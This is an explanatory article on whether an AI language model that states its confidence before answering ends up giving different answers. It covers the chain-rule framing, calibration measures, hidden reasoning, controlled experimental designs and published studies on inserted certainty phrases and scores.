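# Does declaring confidence before answering change what a language model answers

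## Why the order of a response could matter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it writes the replies in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers often want the model to state more than its answer, such as how sure it is, which option it prefers before it explains the choice, or whether it broke an instruction. A declaration is any such statement that the model makes as a separate part of its response. Where developers place the declaration may affect what the response says, because a model writes its response in order and bases each part on the parts before it.

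### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in the whole text so far (the instructions, the question and whatever the model has already written) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The model can write a correction later on, but it cannot delete anything. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of many small steps, a form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use for the answers they sample. With the vertical bar read as "given":

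P(response | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A confidence-first response states the model's confidence before its answer, and a confidence-last response states it afterward. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence-first responses, in which the model writes a score between two tags and then the answer. The score takes only about ten tokens, so a program can read it and, for example, send a hard question to a stronger model before the first model starts its answer. But those tokens are also input to everything the model writes next. People who have just written that they are unsure tend to continue differently from people who have just written that they are certain, and a network trained on human text could plausibly have learned to do the same.

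Grouping the tokens into two blocks gives the chain rule for a confidence-first response:

P(confidence, answer | question) = P(confidence | question) × P(answer | question, confidence)

The last factor could cause the problem. For a confidence-last response, the factors are instead P(answer | question) and P(confidence | question, answer), so the model samples its answer before it states any confidence.

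A model asked the same question many times might write "high" in 80% of runs and then answer A with probability 0.9. In the other 20%, it might write "low" and then answer A with probability 0.4.

| Level written | Share of runs | Probability of A after it | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| low | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| all runs | 1.0 | | 0.80 |

When the model declares its confidence first, it answers A 80% of the time overall. If it also answers A 80% of the time without declaring, then declaring hasn't changed how often it answers A. The answer still depends on the level declared, because a developer who wrote "low" into every response would see A fall to 40%. It is also possible that the model would answer A 70% of the time after either level and 80% of the time with no declaration. In that case, the level would have no effect, but declaring would still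 make A less frequent. Whether declaring changes the answers and whether the answer depends on the level declared are therefore separate questions, and an experiment may settle only one of them.

### Three causes of change

Psychologists have encountered this problem in people. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) defines reactivity as a change in task performance caused by completing a self-report measure. For a language model, reactivity means a change in the answer caused by the request to declare confidence or by the declaration itself.

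A developer who changes a prompt from "answer the question" to "state your confidence, then answer" changes three things. The prompt now includes notice that the model must state its confidence, the response must begin with a confidence statement, whatever its content, and that statement gives a particular level. An effect from one of these changes may need a different remedy from an effect of another. For instance, rewording the request may remove an effect of the notice, but there is no reason to expect it to remove an effect of the stated level.

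The effect of advance notice that a confidence score is required is the easiest to isolate, because when the score comes last, nothing else about it can affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models of modest size for an answer followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10, then repeated eight classification tasks without requesting the score. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, hardly changed. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, it was 0.405 both with and without the request under one of the two prompts; for instruction-tuned models it was 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without. The average probability that base models gave their chosen option was slightly lower with the request, at 0.569 compared with 0.617 without it. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, so this is good evidence against a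 large effect on accuracy but weaker evidence against any effect on answers.

The wording of a confidence question may by itself affect how people perform. Double and Birney gave online participants a reasoning test of 12 puzzles. After each puzzle, one group rated how confident they were in their answer, another rated how "confident" they were that two coloured squares matched, and a control group rated to what extent the squares matched. Average scores did not differ significantly (7.06, 7.18 and 6.88). But in both groups that saw the word "confident", including the one that rated only the squares, participants who had predicted a high score for themselves did better relative to the controls than those who had predicted a low one. These interactions were only just significant (p = .048 and .034). In a second experiment, asking "how likely" produced no significant interaction, but its effect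 did not differ significantly from that of "how confident" either. This evidence is suggestive at best, but it means that a control prompt for a language model should match the wording as well as the layout.

Having to declare confidence could also make answering harder. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) showed participants two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which had more. Participants who only chose left or right were correct 79.2% of the time, and those who chose and then rated their confidence were correct 79.8% of the time. When participants gave the choice and rating as one decision, such as "definitely left" or "maybe left", accuracy dropped to 71.3%. Double and Birney point out that a rating made after a decision can influence it only through the expectation of the rating and through ratings on earlier trials.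 The same applies when a language model states its confidence after answering, with earlier turns of the conversation in place of earlier trials. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, because Double and Birney's explanation involves competition for limited mental resources, and a network may have no counterpart to that.

That leaves the level, "high" rather than "low" in the example above. The commitment effect is the part of reactivity in which later text changes to agree with what the model declared earlier. It most threatens an honest explanation, because a model that has written "95%" may then leave out its doubts.

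Many experiments vary all of these factors together. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), for example, models had to hold on to an answer through several rounds of persuasion. The paper reports that requiring a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer changed robustness a great deal, but in no consistent direction. On one dataset, robustness fell by 67.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and rose by 38.1 for a small Llama model. The notice, the act of writing a score and the scores from earlier rounds were all present, so these changes cannot be attributed to any one of them.

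Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, come closer to separating these effects by comparing three prompts, which ask for only an answer, only a confidence score, or both. They identified two directions in the network's activations, one associated with high stated confidence and the other with high accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the two were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 (where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). With the joint prompt they were opposed, down to −0.63. Combining the tasks therefore changes how at least one 7-billion-parameter model represents its confidence. However, the joint prompt doesn't separate the effects of knowing that a confidence score is required, writing the score, and the level stated, and the opposed directions don't show that the model's answers changed.

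### Measuring stated confidence

Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in words or numbers. It differs from the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, and the two agree poorly. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between them on individual questions across the settings they tested.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three usual measures. Let *p* be the confidence stated for an answer, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

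Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *c*)² over all answers. Lower is better for both of these measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5.

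A low ECE on its own is easy to achieve. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and each get six right. One states 60% confidence every time. The other states 80% on six questions, getting five right, and 20% on the remaining four, getting one right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Varied model | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The constant model has the better ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. This happens in practice. Finlay and colleagues used a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence first. On mathematics problems, the model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy was 0.828, and a constant guess of 0.828 would have given a Brier score of 0.142, compared with the model's 0.143.

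A more important limit here is that all three measures compare the confidence with the answer the model went on to give, and none of them measures whether the confidence changed that answer. In the earlier example of the model that writes "high" or "low", suppose that A is the correct answer and that "high" means 90% and "low" means 40%. The model is then perfectly calibrated on that question, even though writing "low" is what reduces its accuracy to 40%. Good calibration therefore doesn't show whether a declaration of confidence predicts errors or causes them.

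### Hidden reasoning

This section has so far assumed that the model writes the declaration first, which is no longer safe to assume with most current models. A reasoning model writes out its working before its visible response, and the user usually does not see that working. The blog post *what is reasoning* uses OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to show how ordinary the mechanism is. The model writes a marker that opens an analysis part, works through the problem in normal text, then writes another marker and the final answer. A parser separates the analysis from the answer, but the network processes both as one text, so the hidden part is input to the visible part just as any earlier text would be.

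Developers often cannot switch off this hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject requests to disable it. The interface returns at most a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens, and its GPT-6.2 models do not accept a setting of no reasoning. Hidden reasoning is not always present, however, and does not always come first. Claude may skip it on a simple request, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in the manual for its testing software that GPT-5.6 models may do the same on prompts they treat as easy. Some OpenAI models can also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. With the same prompt template, a model can therefore declare its confidence before any reasoning on an easy question and after pages of reasoning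 on a hard one.

This changes what an observed dependence means. Write the hidden reasoning into the chain rule:

P(confidence, answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(confidence | question, reasoning) × P(answer | question, reasoning, confidence)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning that the model might have written. Now imagine that in 80% of runs the working comes out clean. The model then writes "high" and answers A with probability 0.9, and it would have done so whatever level stood there. In the other 20% the working is a muddle, the model writes "low", and it answers A with probability 0.4, again regardless of the level. An observer who sees only the visible responses gets exactly the same figures as before, from a declaration that does nothing. Without hidden reasoning that explanation is not available for repeated runs on one question: the input is identical in every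 run, so if the declaration comes first, the level written is the only thing that can separate the "high" runs from the "low" ones when the answer begins.

### Two rival readings

There are two accounts of an early declaration to test against the evidence. In the first, the declaration influences what follows: the stated confidence level or verdict makes the model more likely to give an answer and explanation that fit it, and a different declaration would have produced a different response. In the second, the declaration reflects what was already settled in the network's activations or hidden reasoning, so replacing or removing it would not change the answer. A developer who believes the first account should move the declaration to the end or into a separate request. If the second is right, declaring early does no harm and makes the declaration available sooner.

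Work on where confidence comes from gives some support to each. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds most of the signal behind a stated score after the answer. A linear readout explained about 75% of the variance in confidence at a position just after the answer, but only about 20% at the last token before it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also elicits confidence after the answer, in a separate call, and finds that it reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. If confidence is mostly an assessment of a finished answer, a score written beforehand contains little information about the answer and has more scope to constrain it.

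Miao and Ungar found contrary evidence. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a single direction in the activations correlated at 0.80 with how often the model would get the question right. Some information relevant to confidence is therefore available before the model answers, but it concerns the model's chance of getting the question right, which Finlay and colleagues distinguish from the chance that a particular answer is correct. Both accounts could hold for the same model. When one answer is overwhelmingly likely, P(answer | question, confidence) may be nearly the same at every confidence level, but when several answers are about equally likely, a single word could change which one the model gives.

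## How to test whether a declaration changes the answer

To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter can change or remove the declaration and see whether the answers change. The test requires several versions of one request, each differing from another in only one way, and a count of the answers that differ. Psychologists developed the simplest form of this test in studies of people.

### The comparison in psychology

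In the basic design, some participants rate their confidence after each item of a task, while others do the same task without ratings. The effect of the ratings on performance is called reactivity, which is positive if performance improves and negative if it worsens. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, reviewed the results and found no consistent direction. In one of their own experiments, participants who rated their confidence did better on a test of abstract reasoning. A study of managers suggested that ratings impaired performance on the same kind of test, and an experiment with general knowledge questions found no effect.

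Double and Birney advise researchers to run an experiment both with and without confidence ratings, but they warn that equal averages cannot rule out reactivity. In one experiment, the two groups had similar average scores only because the ratings helped people with high self-confidence and hurt people with low self-confidence. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people how much they liked a series of paintings, on a scale from −10 to +10. The average liking rating was 0.71 among people who also rated their confidence and 0.69 among those who did not. The squared liking ratings, which measure how extreme a response is in either direction, averaged 26.46 and 21.98 respectively. That difference was only just significant (p = .046), but comparing only the average liking ratings would have missed it.

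Rating confidence also takes time and a key press, so a control group that does nothing instead is a poor match. In *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had participants press a number key in every trial. In some blocks the number was a confidence rating, and in the others it was one that the computer had marked at random. Rating confidence slowed decisions in both healthy participants and patients with depression, but raised accuracy only in the healthy participants.

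Having time to decide before the declaration also matters. In the experiment described in the previous section, people were less accurate when they had to give a choice and a confidence rating as one decision. Double and Birney repeated it but showed half of the participants a blank screen for 4.5 seconds between the dots and the response buttons. Those participants could decide before they saw that they had to give a rating, and their accuracy did not fall. Hidden reasoning might protect a language model in the same way, since it also lets the model settle on an answer before the declaration, though this is only an analogy.

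### Six conditions

Language models are easier to test than people in two ways. Starting a new conversation for each question keeps earlier trials from affecting the answer, and the experimenter can write part of the model's response. This makes six conditions possible, all with the same questions and with wording as similar as the conditions allow.

| Condition | Does the prompt ask for confidence? | What stands before the answer |
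|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | nothing |
| Confidence-last | yes | nothing |
| Confidence-first | yes | a level that the model chose |
| Inserted declaration | yes | a level that the experimenter chose |
| Neutral phrase | yes | an inserted phrase of equal length that states no level |
| Separate call | only after the answer is complete | nothing |

Comparing answer only with confidence-last isolates the effect of advance notice, because the answer comes straight after the prompt in both.

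To measure the effect of having to open with a confidence statement, whatever its content, the experimenter compares confidence-last with inserted declarations, averaged over a range of levels. Part of any difference may have nothing to do with confidence. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation and pushes the question further back, so even an empty phrase could help or hinder. To measure that part, the experimenter inserts a neutral phrase, such as "Response format: standard", adjusted to have as many tokens as the declaration. The remaining difference, between the neutral phrase and the average inserted declaration, is due to the confidence statement itself. The comparison with confidence-last can't be perfectly controlled, because a prompt that asks for confidence first must differ by a few words from one that asks for it last.

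Comparing a model's answers after two different inserted declarations, such as "Confidence: 90%" and "Confidence: 30%", measures the effect of the stated confidence level. This is the cleanest comparison in the design because the question and prompt stay the same and only the number changes. The experiments in the next section, which insert phrases of certainty and doubt, rely on this comparison.

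A developer who only wants to know whether confidence-first is safe can compare it directly with answer-only. This comparison measures the total effect in normal use. Comparing the other pairs of conditions shows where that effect comes from.

Insertion can fail for technical reasons, such as a missing space that changes how the software splits the text into tokens. A simple check is to take the level the model chose in one run and insert it in new runs of the same question. In a model without hidden reasoning, the input is then identical, so the answers should follow the same distribution as when the model chooses that level itself. Kim and Kang (2026) ran a similar check in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, with answers instead of levels. When they wrote a model's own answer back into its response and let it state its confidence again, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022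 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the model is asked for its confidence in a separate call, the confidence question cannot affect the answer, because the first call is the same as the answer-only condition. The separate call shows what confidence the model states about an answer that the statement could not have influenced. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) both collect confidence this way. The second call repeats the question together with the model's earlier answer and, for reasoning models in one condition of *Reported Confidence*, the reasoning that led to it. This method can also test whether the wording of the confidence question changes the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) keeps 99 questions and their original answers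 fixed and asks for confidence again with two prompts that mean the same, so a different score cannot come from a different answer.

### Comparing runs of the same question

The test needs the insertion because hard questions lead a model both to write "low" more often and to answer wrongly more often. In ordinary confidence-first responses, answers after "low" will therefore nearly always be worse than answers after "high", whether or not the declaration affects them.

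An invented example shows how large an effect declaring confidence can appear to have when it has none. A model answers 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, and the confidence level it declares doesn't change any of its answers.

| Questions | Runs with "high" | Right after "high" | Runs with "low" | Right after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard | 200 | 90 (45%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
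| All | 1,100 | 945 (86%) | 900 | 455 (51%) |

In this example, answers after "low" are 35 percentage points less accurate across all the questions, even though the declaration doesn't affect the answers. The difference disappears when easy and hard questions are compared separately. In practice, no measure of difficulty is perfect, and any differences in difficulty it misses will still look like an effect of the declaration.

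Repeated runs of a single question avoid the problem, as long as there is no hidden reasoning. The software draws the level at random, so the level works like the coin toss that assigns patients to a treatment. In symbols:

P(answer | question, model wrote "low") = P(answer | question, experimenter wrote "low")

Any difference between the answers that follow "high" and those that follow "low" is then an effect of the declaration. The experimenter has to compare the answers within each question before averaging across questions, because pooling the runs first would reintroduce question difficulty as a confound.

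The argument works only if the level varies between runs. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model writes the same level every time. Even at higher temperatures, it may write "low" on an easy question only once in a thousand runs. Inserting the level directly supplies the cases that sampling misses. The level must also be the first thing that varies. If the model begins only some runs with a remark such as "This date is well known", that remark can affect both the level and the answer.

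Hidden reasoning, like a shorter remark before the confidence level, can influence both the level and the answer, so the level no longer varies at random between runs. With an open model, an experimenter can restore the randomness by saving one complete piece of hidden reasoning and sampling many levels and answers from the point where it ends. Only the developer can do this with a model that returns just a summary of its reasoning. Other experimenters can still compare runs that ask for confidence first with runs that don't, because they choose which prompt each run receives. This comparison shows whether asking for confidence first changes the answers, but not whether the declared level caused the change.

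### Counting changed answers

Most published comparisons report accuracy, which can hide a large effect. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right when asked only for the answer. When asked to state its confidence first, it changes 60 answers from right to wrong, 50 from wrong to right, and 40 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, although 150 answers changed.

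| | Right with confidence-first | Wrong with confidence-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right with answer only | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong with answer only | 50 | 250 (40 with a different wrong answer) |

With confidence-first, 150 answers changed, while accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 70.0% without it. The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's, which ignores questions where both answers are right or both are wrong and checks whether the rest split evenly. Its statistic here is (60 − 50)² ÷ (60 + 50) = 0.91, which gives p = 0.34. An experimenter who relied only on this test would report no effect on accuracy, and many readers would wrongly take that to mean no effect on the answers.

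Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without declaring its confidence first, and 150 answers differ. Some of those would have changed anyway, because a model that samples its tokens does not always give the same answer twice. The experimenter therefore needs to run the answer-only condition a second time. If 40 answers differ between the two answer-only runs, the change rate is 15.0% between conditions and 4.0% between repeats. That gap is far too large to be chance, since McNemar's test on 150 against 40 gives a statistic of 64 even if no question appears in both counts.

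A repeat of only one condition can still mislead. Take a question on which the model answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40% with answer only, but always answers A with confidence-first. Two answer-only runs differ 48% of the time, while an answer-only run and a confidence-first run differ only 40% of the time. The declaration has a strong effect here, yet the change rate is below the repeat rate. The remedy is to repeat both conditions and subtract the average of the two repeat rates. If *p* is the probability of a given answer with answer only and *q* is its probability with confidence-first, then for independent runs:

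change rate − average repeat rate = (1 − Σ *pq*) − ½[(1 − Σ *p*²) + (1 − Σ *q*²)] = ½ Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where the sums run over all possible answers. The result is zero only if both conditions give every answer with the same probability. For the question above it is 40% − 24% = 16%. For the 1,000 questions, if repeating confidence-first also changes 40 answers, it is 11%.

The repeats are still needed at temperature zero, because small numerical differences, for instance from processing questions in batches, can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Some hosted models also do not allow a temperature of zero. For example, the endpoint for Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* accepted no temperature setting.

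The experimenter also has to decide when two answers count as different. This is easy with multiple-choice letters, but in free text an exact string comparison treats "J. F. Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy" as a change. Exact-match grading has the same problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* audited such grades on 100 trivia questions and found that four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 had been marked wrong. After correcting these and removing one disputed question, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5. An error of four or five points is larger than many of the effects these experiments look for, and it will not cancel out if one prompt leads the model to phrase its answers differently.

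### Removing the confidence request

The largest comparison of models with and without a confidence request is Zhang and colleagues' study of 30 models. Accuracy hardly changed, and the probabilities of base models changed slightly. None of the measures changed significantly for instruction-tuned models.

Of the six conditions, Zhang and colleagues compared only the answer-only and confidence-last conditions, so their result doesn't show whether declaring confidence before answering changes the answer. They also compared only averages, so we don't know how many individual answers changed (150 in the invented example).

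The prompts also differed in more than the request for confidence. When asked for confidence, the instruction-tuned models received a long instruction that included advice to pick the closest option if unsure, whereas the control prompt had a short instruction about format. One of the two confidence prompts for base models had a similar mismatch with its control. The other differed from its control only in a sentence after each question and in the scores attached to two worked examples. With that prompt, normalized accuracy was 0.413, compared with 0.405 for its control (p = .62), and the average probability of the chosen option was 0.596, compared with 0.617. The average probability differed more between the two confidence prompts (0.569 and 0.596), so wording appears to matter at least as much as whether the prompt asks for confidence.

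The worked examples could also have lowered a base model's probabilities, separately from the request to declare confidence. They ended with scores of 5 and 6 out of 10, or 4 and 5, so the model's prompt already contained two declarations of middling confidence. Zhang and colleagues chose these scores partly for their good accuracy in a trial with three models and three of the tasks, which may have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

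In a smaller study, the same group drew 16 responses per question from GPT-4.1 nano and chose the final answer by vote. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time when the prompt didn't ask for confidence. When the prompt did ask, and each vote was weighted by the stated score from 0 to 10, the result was right 78.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the weights, but the confidence request could also have improved the answers themselves. An unweighted majority vote over the responses that included scores would separate the two explanations.

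### The same answer in different contexts

Counting answers misses any effect too small to change which answer the model gives. Kim and Kang used a finer measure, the probability of a given answer. They had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets, using a prompt that asks for a guess and then for the probability that it is correct. They then placed each answer, unchanged, after different texts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities in each case. Using the geometric mean kept long answers from scoring lower merely because of their length.

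The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757.

Kim and Kang built up the prompt in steps to find what improved the ranking, and very little of the improvement came from the confidence request. The results below are for responses that begin with "Guess:".

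| Prompt | Average token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without its probability request | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give a short guess accounts for most of the change, presumably because a chat model would otherwise begin with a full sentence. Adding the probability request lowered AUROC by 0.002. When the responses began with "Answer:" instead, the same request lowered AUROC by 0.033 and barely changed the average probability (0.608 and 0.612). The effect of an edit depends on the rest of the prompt, and Kim and Kang decline to assign each part a fixed share of the total.

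Some of the rise from 0.663 to 0.732 in the last step may come from selection rather than from the request's effect on the level of the probabilities. The answers came from the full prompt, and a model's answer naturally scores well after the prompt that produced it. To measure this, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction alone. The two sets scored almost the same after the bare question, but the first set scored 0.187 higher after the full prompt.

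In the second set, the two prompts gave different strings on an average of 59.5% of the questions, even though the models always took the most probable token. The experiment does not show how much of this difference the request for a probability caused, because the prompts also differ in their template. For three of the five models, Kim and Kang also generated one set of answers in batches and the other set one question at a time, and they do not report how often repeating the same prompt changed the answer. The 59.5% counts every difference in spelling or phrasing, so it is an upper limit on how many answers changed in meaning between these two prompts.

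The confidence prompt without its probability request would be a suitable control. This version already exists, made by deleting three phrases and changing nothing else, but it was used only to score existing answers. Generating new answers with it, and running both conditions a second time, would show how many answers the request changes.

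## What a stated level of confidence does to the answer that follows

Some experiments keep the question fixed and vary the stated confidence. When the experimenter writes the confidence into the text, the result shows whether a stated level can change an answer, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because a model that chooses its own level may almost never state the ones that have an effect. Inserted and self-chosen declarations should therefore be considered separately.

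### Certainty phrases in earlier models

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested 50 phrases of certainty and doubt, such as "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", on models that are now several generations old. They placed each phrase after a trivia question for the model to continue from. The questions included 200 each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the quiz show Jeopardy!, and 53 about capital cities. They counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in its first ten tokens.

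GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the phrase before its answer. On the capital cities, it was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. Across the four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. On TriviaQA, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. Accuracy was higher with no phrase at all, at 63%, so part of the loss may come from having to continue any such phrase. A few phrases helped slightly, such as "Online says it's", which gave 66%.

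The 86-point range is a poor guide to the effect of declaring confidence. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the loss to factive verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that whatever follows is true. "We realize it's" is an odd way to start answering a trivia question, and GPT-3 may have continued it with something other than a city, which the scoring would count as wrong.

The difference was also smaller in stronger models. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 39.2% after outright assertions of certainty and 46.8% after hedges. The scores were 58.9% and 64.2% for text-davinci-003, a version trained to follow instructions, and 79.3% and 82.2% for GPT-4.

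Zhou and colleagues also inserted confidence levels from 0% to 100%, using seven phrasings such as "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90%. It dropped sharply at 0%, which looks like a commitment effect, since the natural way to complete "I'm 0% sure it's" is with a wrong answer. The results at the top of the scale don't fit that explanation, because GPT-3 gave the correct answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%" in 21 of 28 combinations of phrasing and question set.

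Their explanation is that GPT-3 imitated how people write online. They counted phrases in text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites included in a widely used training dataset. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often hedge out of politeness. Of 100 sampled uses of "100%", only 3 expressed complete certainty, and 44 contained a negation, as in "not 100% sure".

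This explanation is plausible, and Zhou and colleagues ruled out one alternative by finding that a phrase's rarity had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). But they did not train a model on different text to see whether the effect disappeared. If they are right, there is no general reason to expect the same effect from a bare score between two tags, because people rarely write such scores on help forums.

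### Scores inserted into a solution

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, comes closest to a modern test with numerical scores. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step they wrote two percentages, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each faulty solution.

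Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, inserted both percentages, and let the model continue eight times. Both percentages were 95 in one condition and 10 in another. Nothing else differed, as in the comparison of two inserted levels described in the previous section. Theron also ran the procedure on error-free solutions to see how a low score affects work that is going well. All the problems were ones the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

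| Model | Correct from a wrong step, after 95% | Correct from a wrong step, after 10% | Correct from sound work, after 95% | Correct from sound work, after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

In every model, a low stated confidence score made the model more likely both to recover from an error and to abandon a correct solution. All eight differences are statistically significant, but the Phi-4 figures for wrong steps are based on only 25 truncated solutions and have wide margins (12.5% to 38.0% for the 10% score).

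A score of 50% had most of the effect of a score of 10% in every model except Llama. The low scores also made the models use more words such as "wait", "recalculate" and "mistake". The share of Llama's continuations from wrong steps that contained such words rose from 17.3% after a score of 95% to 33.9% after 10%. A sentence saying that the step contained an error worked better than a low score, raising Llama's success rate to 35.2%.

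Whether low scores do more good than harm depends on where they appear. Theron works out how often the step before a low score must really be wrong for the score to pay off:

break-even share = loss on sound work ÷ (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound work)

This share is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, for Llama. It is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. A model that wrote low scores at random would usually harm its answers, because most steps in most solutions are sound.

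The prompt can increase the effect of the stated confidence. In a second version, Theron told the models to re-examine earlier steps if their stated confidence that the work was sound fell below 50%. With that rule, a stated confidence of 10% on sound work cut Llama's success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%, and 91.7% of those continuations contained words of reconsideration.

The experiment provides limited evidence about confidence-first responses for two reasons. First, the score was inserted after a step the model had already written, so the model can respond to a low score by going back to check that step. At the start of a response there is nothing to check, and a low score might instead make the model work more carefully, guess or decline to answer. Second, the experiment had no condition in which a neutral phrase replaced the tag or the tag was left out, so it measures the effect of the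 score's level but not whether having to write scores changes the answers by itself.

### Inserted text in reasoning

Inserted statements can also influence a model in the middle of its reasoning. In an experiment reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers cut off an agent's reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence and made the model choose an action immediately. When the sentence asserted that the action the model currently favoured was correct, the average probability of that action rose from 0.757 to 0.989. Such a sentence names an action, so it is closer to a verdict than to a confidence level.

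In that experiment's control condition, a sentence of similar form that named no action still changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, so a test of declarations needs the neutral-phrase condition. Sentences that argued for the second-best action also had less effect later in the reasoning (the correlation between effect and progress was −0.436). This fits the idea that models are harder to redirect after longer reasoning, though the model's preference also tends to be stronger by then.

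In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) instead used the prompt to influence the wording of the reasoning. They first looked for phrases associated with a high probability for the chosen option. Few were statements of certainty, and many combined words such as "options", "hmm" and "wait". They then told seven models either to avoid or to use the five phrases with the strongest association.

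| Reasoning model | Accuracy, no instruction | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Phi-4 (reasoning) | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

Both instructions moved accuracy in the same direction in these three models. They should have had opposite effects if the phrases were responsible, so the extra instruction is a more likely cause. The results suggest that a prompt about wording can shift a reasoning model's accuracy by six to eight points, which is another reason to match prompts closely.

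### Scores that the model chooses

The models in Theron's experiment responded to low confidence scores but almost never gave them. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% in Qwen to 99.9% in Phi-4. Stated confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of errors in each of the other three models. Replacing the models' own scores with 95% therefore changed little. Qwen, for example, recovered from 21.4% of errors with its own scores and from 21.2% with the inserted ones.

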